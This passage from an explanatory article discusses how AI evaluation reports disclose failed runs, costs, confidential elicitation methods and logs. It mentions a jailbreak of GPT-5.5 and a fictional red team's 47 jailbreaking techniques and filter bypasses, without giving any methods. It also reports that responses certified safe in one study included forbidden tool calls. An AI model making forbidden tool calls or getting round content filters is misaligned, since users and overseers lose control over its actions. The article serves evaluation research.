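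Evaluation software may be part of the problem. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. They scored 51 entries, because one repository handled failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the software dropped failures without a visible count. In 11, it included them in the score without flagging them, and in the other nine, it logged them somewhere other than beside the score. Changing these defaults could improve many reports without relying on each researcher remembering a checklist.

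### What disclosure costs

Writing down the configuration takes little effort. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the Core 3 would take about 500 characters, or two sentences, in most papers. A harness can record its own version, token count and run dates automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their schema so that a reader could score a paper in about an hour without running a model.

The costs rise when a standard calls for new measurements. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in each of two harnesses. One run of the benchmark with Model K costs $470. If Model L costs the same, comparing the two models costs $940 in one harness and $1,880 in two. The second harness also takes staff time to set up, and one run per combination may be too few to separate the effects from noise.

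Expert checks can cost more than computing. In one of STREAM's invented examples, three experts grade 192 answers to check an automated grader. If each expert graded every answer at eight minutes per answer, a figure from another example, they would need about 77 hours in total. McCaslin and colleagues do not require such a check, and give full credit to a report that briefly explains why the evaluators skipped it. This keeps the standard affordable, but it also lets a report get full credit on that criterion with an untested grader.

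Academic teams also have to pay for access to expensive models, and a checklist doesn't help with that. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders cover API costs and require disclosure in return. They have not estimated how much either measure would help.

### Confidential details and dangerous methods

Describing elicitation in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it may also help an attacker. For instance, publishing the prompts and harness behind UK AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 would have made it easier for others to check the result, but also to copy the attack.

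STREAM's sample wording shows how much a report can disclose without giving instructions. It describes a fictional team that spent 240 person-hours developing 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around content filters and three ways to recover removed knowledge. Readers learn how much effort the team made, but they can't tell whether the 47 techniques were weak and missed an obvious strong one.

When a report withholds sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. The statement is most useful if the third party explains what it checked. "We reviewed the methods" is much weaker than "we repeated 20 of the attacks and obtained similar results". Readers must still trust the third party, and other researchers can't use the hidden details to improve their own tests.

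The law also allows for confidentiality. Under the EU code, developers send the full model report to the AI Office instead of publishing it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These arrangements help a regulator more than an outside researcher who wants to compare two models.

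Commercial secrecy can restrict what outside evaluators publish even when a method is harmless. OpenAI, for example, has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. An evaluator may need such material to reach a sound conclusion but not have permission to release it. Publishing transcripts can also spoil a private test, because future models could train on the tasks and solutions.

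Under Masters and colleagues' proposal, an evaluator can release full logs, redacted logs, logs with restricted access, a summary derived from the logs, or only a description of what logs exist. The accompanying card lists what the evaluator left out and why. In the sample entry, the evaluator of Model K publishes 60 transcripts and restricts the other 20. The 60 would be misleading if the evaluator chose them because they looked good, so the report should explain how it chose them. A random sample would be better where safety allows it.

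### Better inferences or more paperwork

A fully completed reporting form can still describe a poor evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or of the conclusions about risk. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their audit records whether authors described their prompting, not whether the prompting was good. If developers or journals rewarded completeness alone, evaluators might spend time on the form instead of on elicitation.

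The best evidence that disclosure helps readers draw better conclusions comes from Masters and colleagues, who rescored saved outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the scoring rule. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On tau-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in a different order under different graders. With the saved outputs, a reader who disagrees with the published rule can calculate the score under another one without paying for new runs.

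Logs also let others answer questions that the original researchers did not ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public records of GAP, a study of tool safety, and found that 20.6% of the responses it had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls. In records from the theorem-proving system COPRA, longer searches were associated with fewer successful proofs. Harder theorems probably need longer searches and are proved less often, so this doesn't show that searching longer does harm.

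A disagreement over scores can be impossible to resolve when nobody publishes the outputs. Masters and colleagues cite two sets of evaluation code that scored the same LLaMA-65B weights at 63.7 and 48.8 on a broad knowledge test. The two sets differed in how they worded the prompts and extracted the answers. A third party could not recalculate one score using the other's method because neither set came with its prompts and outputs.

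Disclosure doesn't make scores comparable, however. If one team tests Model K in a plain harness and another tests Model L in a heavily tuned one, readers can tell from two complete entries that the scores aren't comparable, but not which model is better. Finding that out requires a controlled comparison of the kind Zhu and colleagues want. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop people from choosing a harness that favors their model.

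Even so, a few of the extra lines can change what a careful reader concludes. Model K's score alone is 30%. The full entry shows that 38 of its 56 unsuccessful runs ended because the agent ran out of tokens, while only three ended in refusals. A reader who wants to know what K might do for a better-funded attacker can see that a larger token budget is the first thing to test, and that removing the refusals could add at most three tasks to the score.
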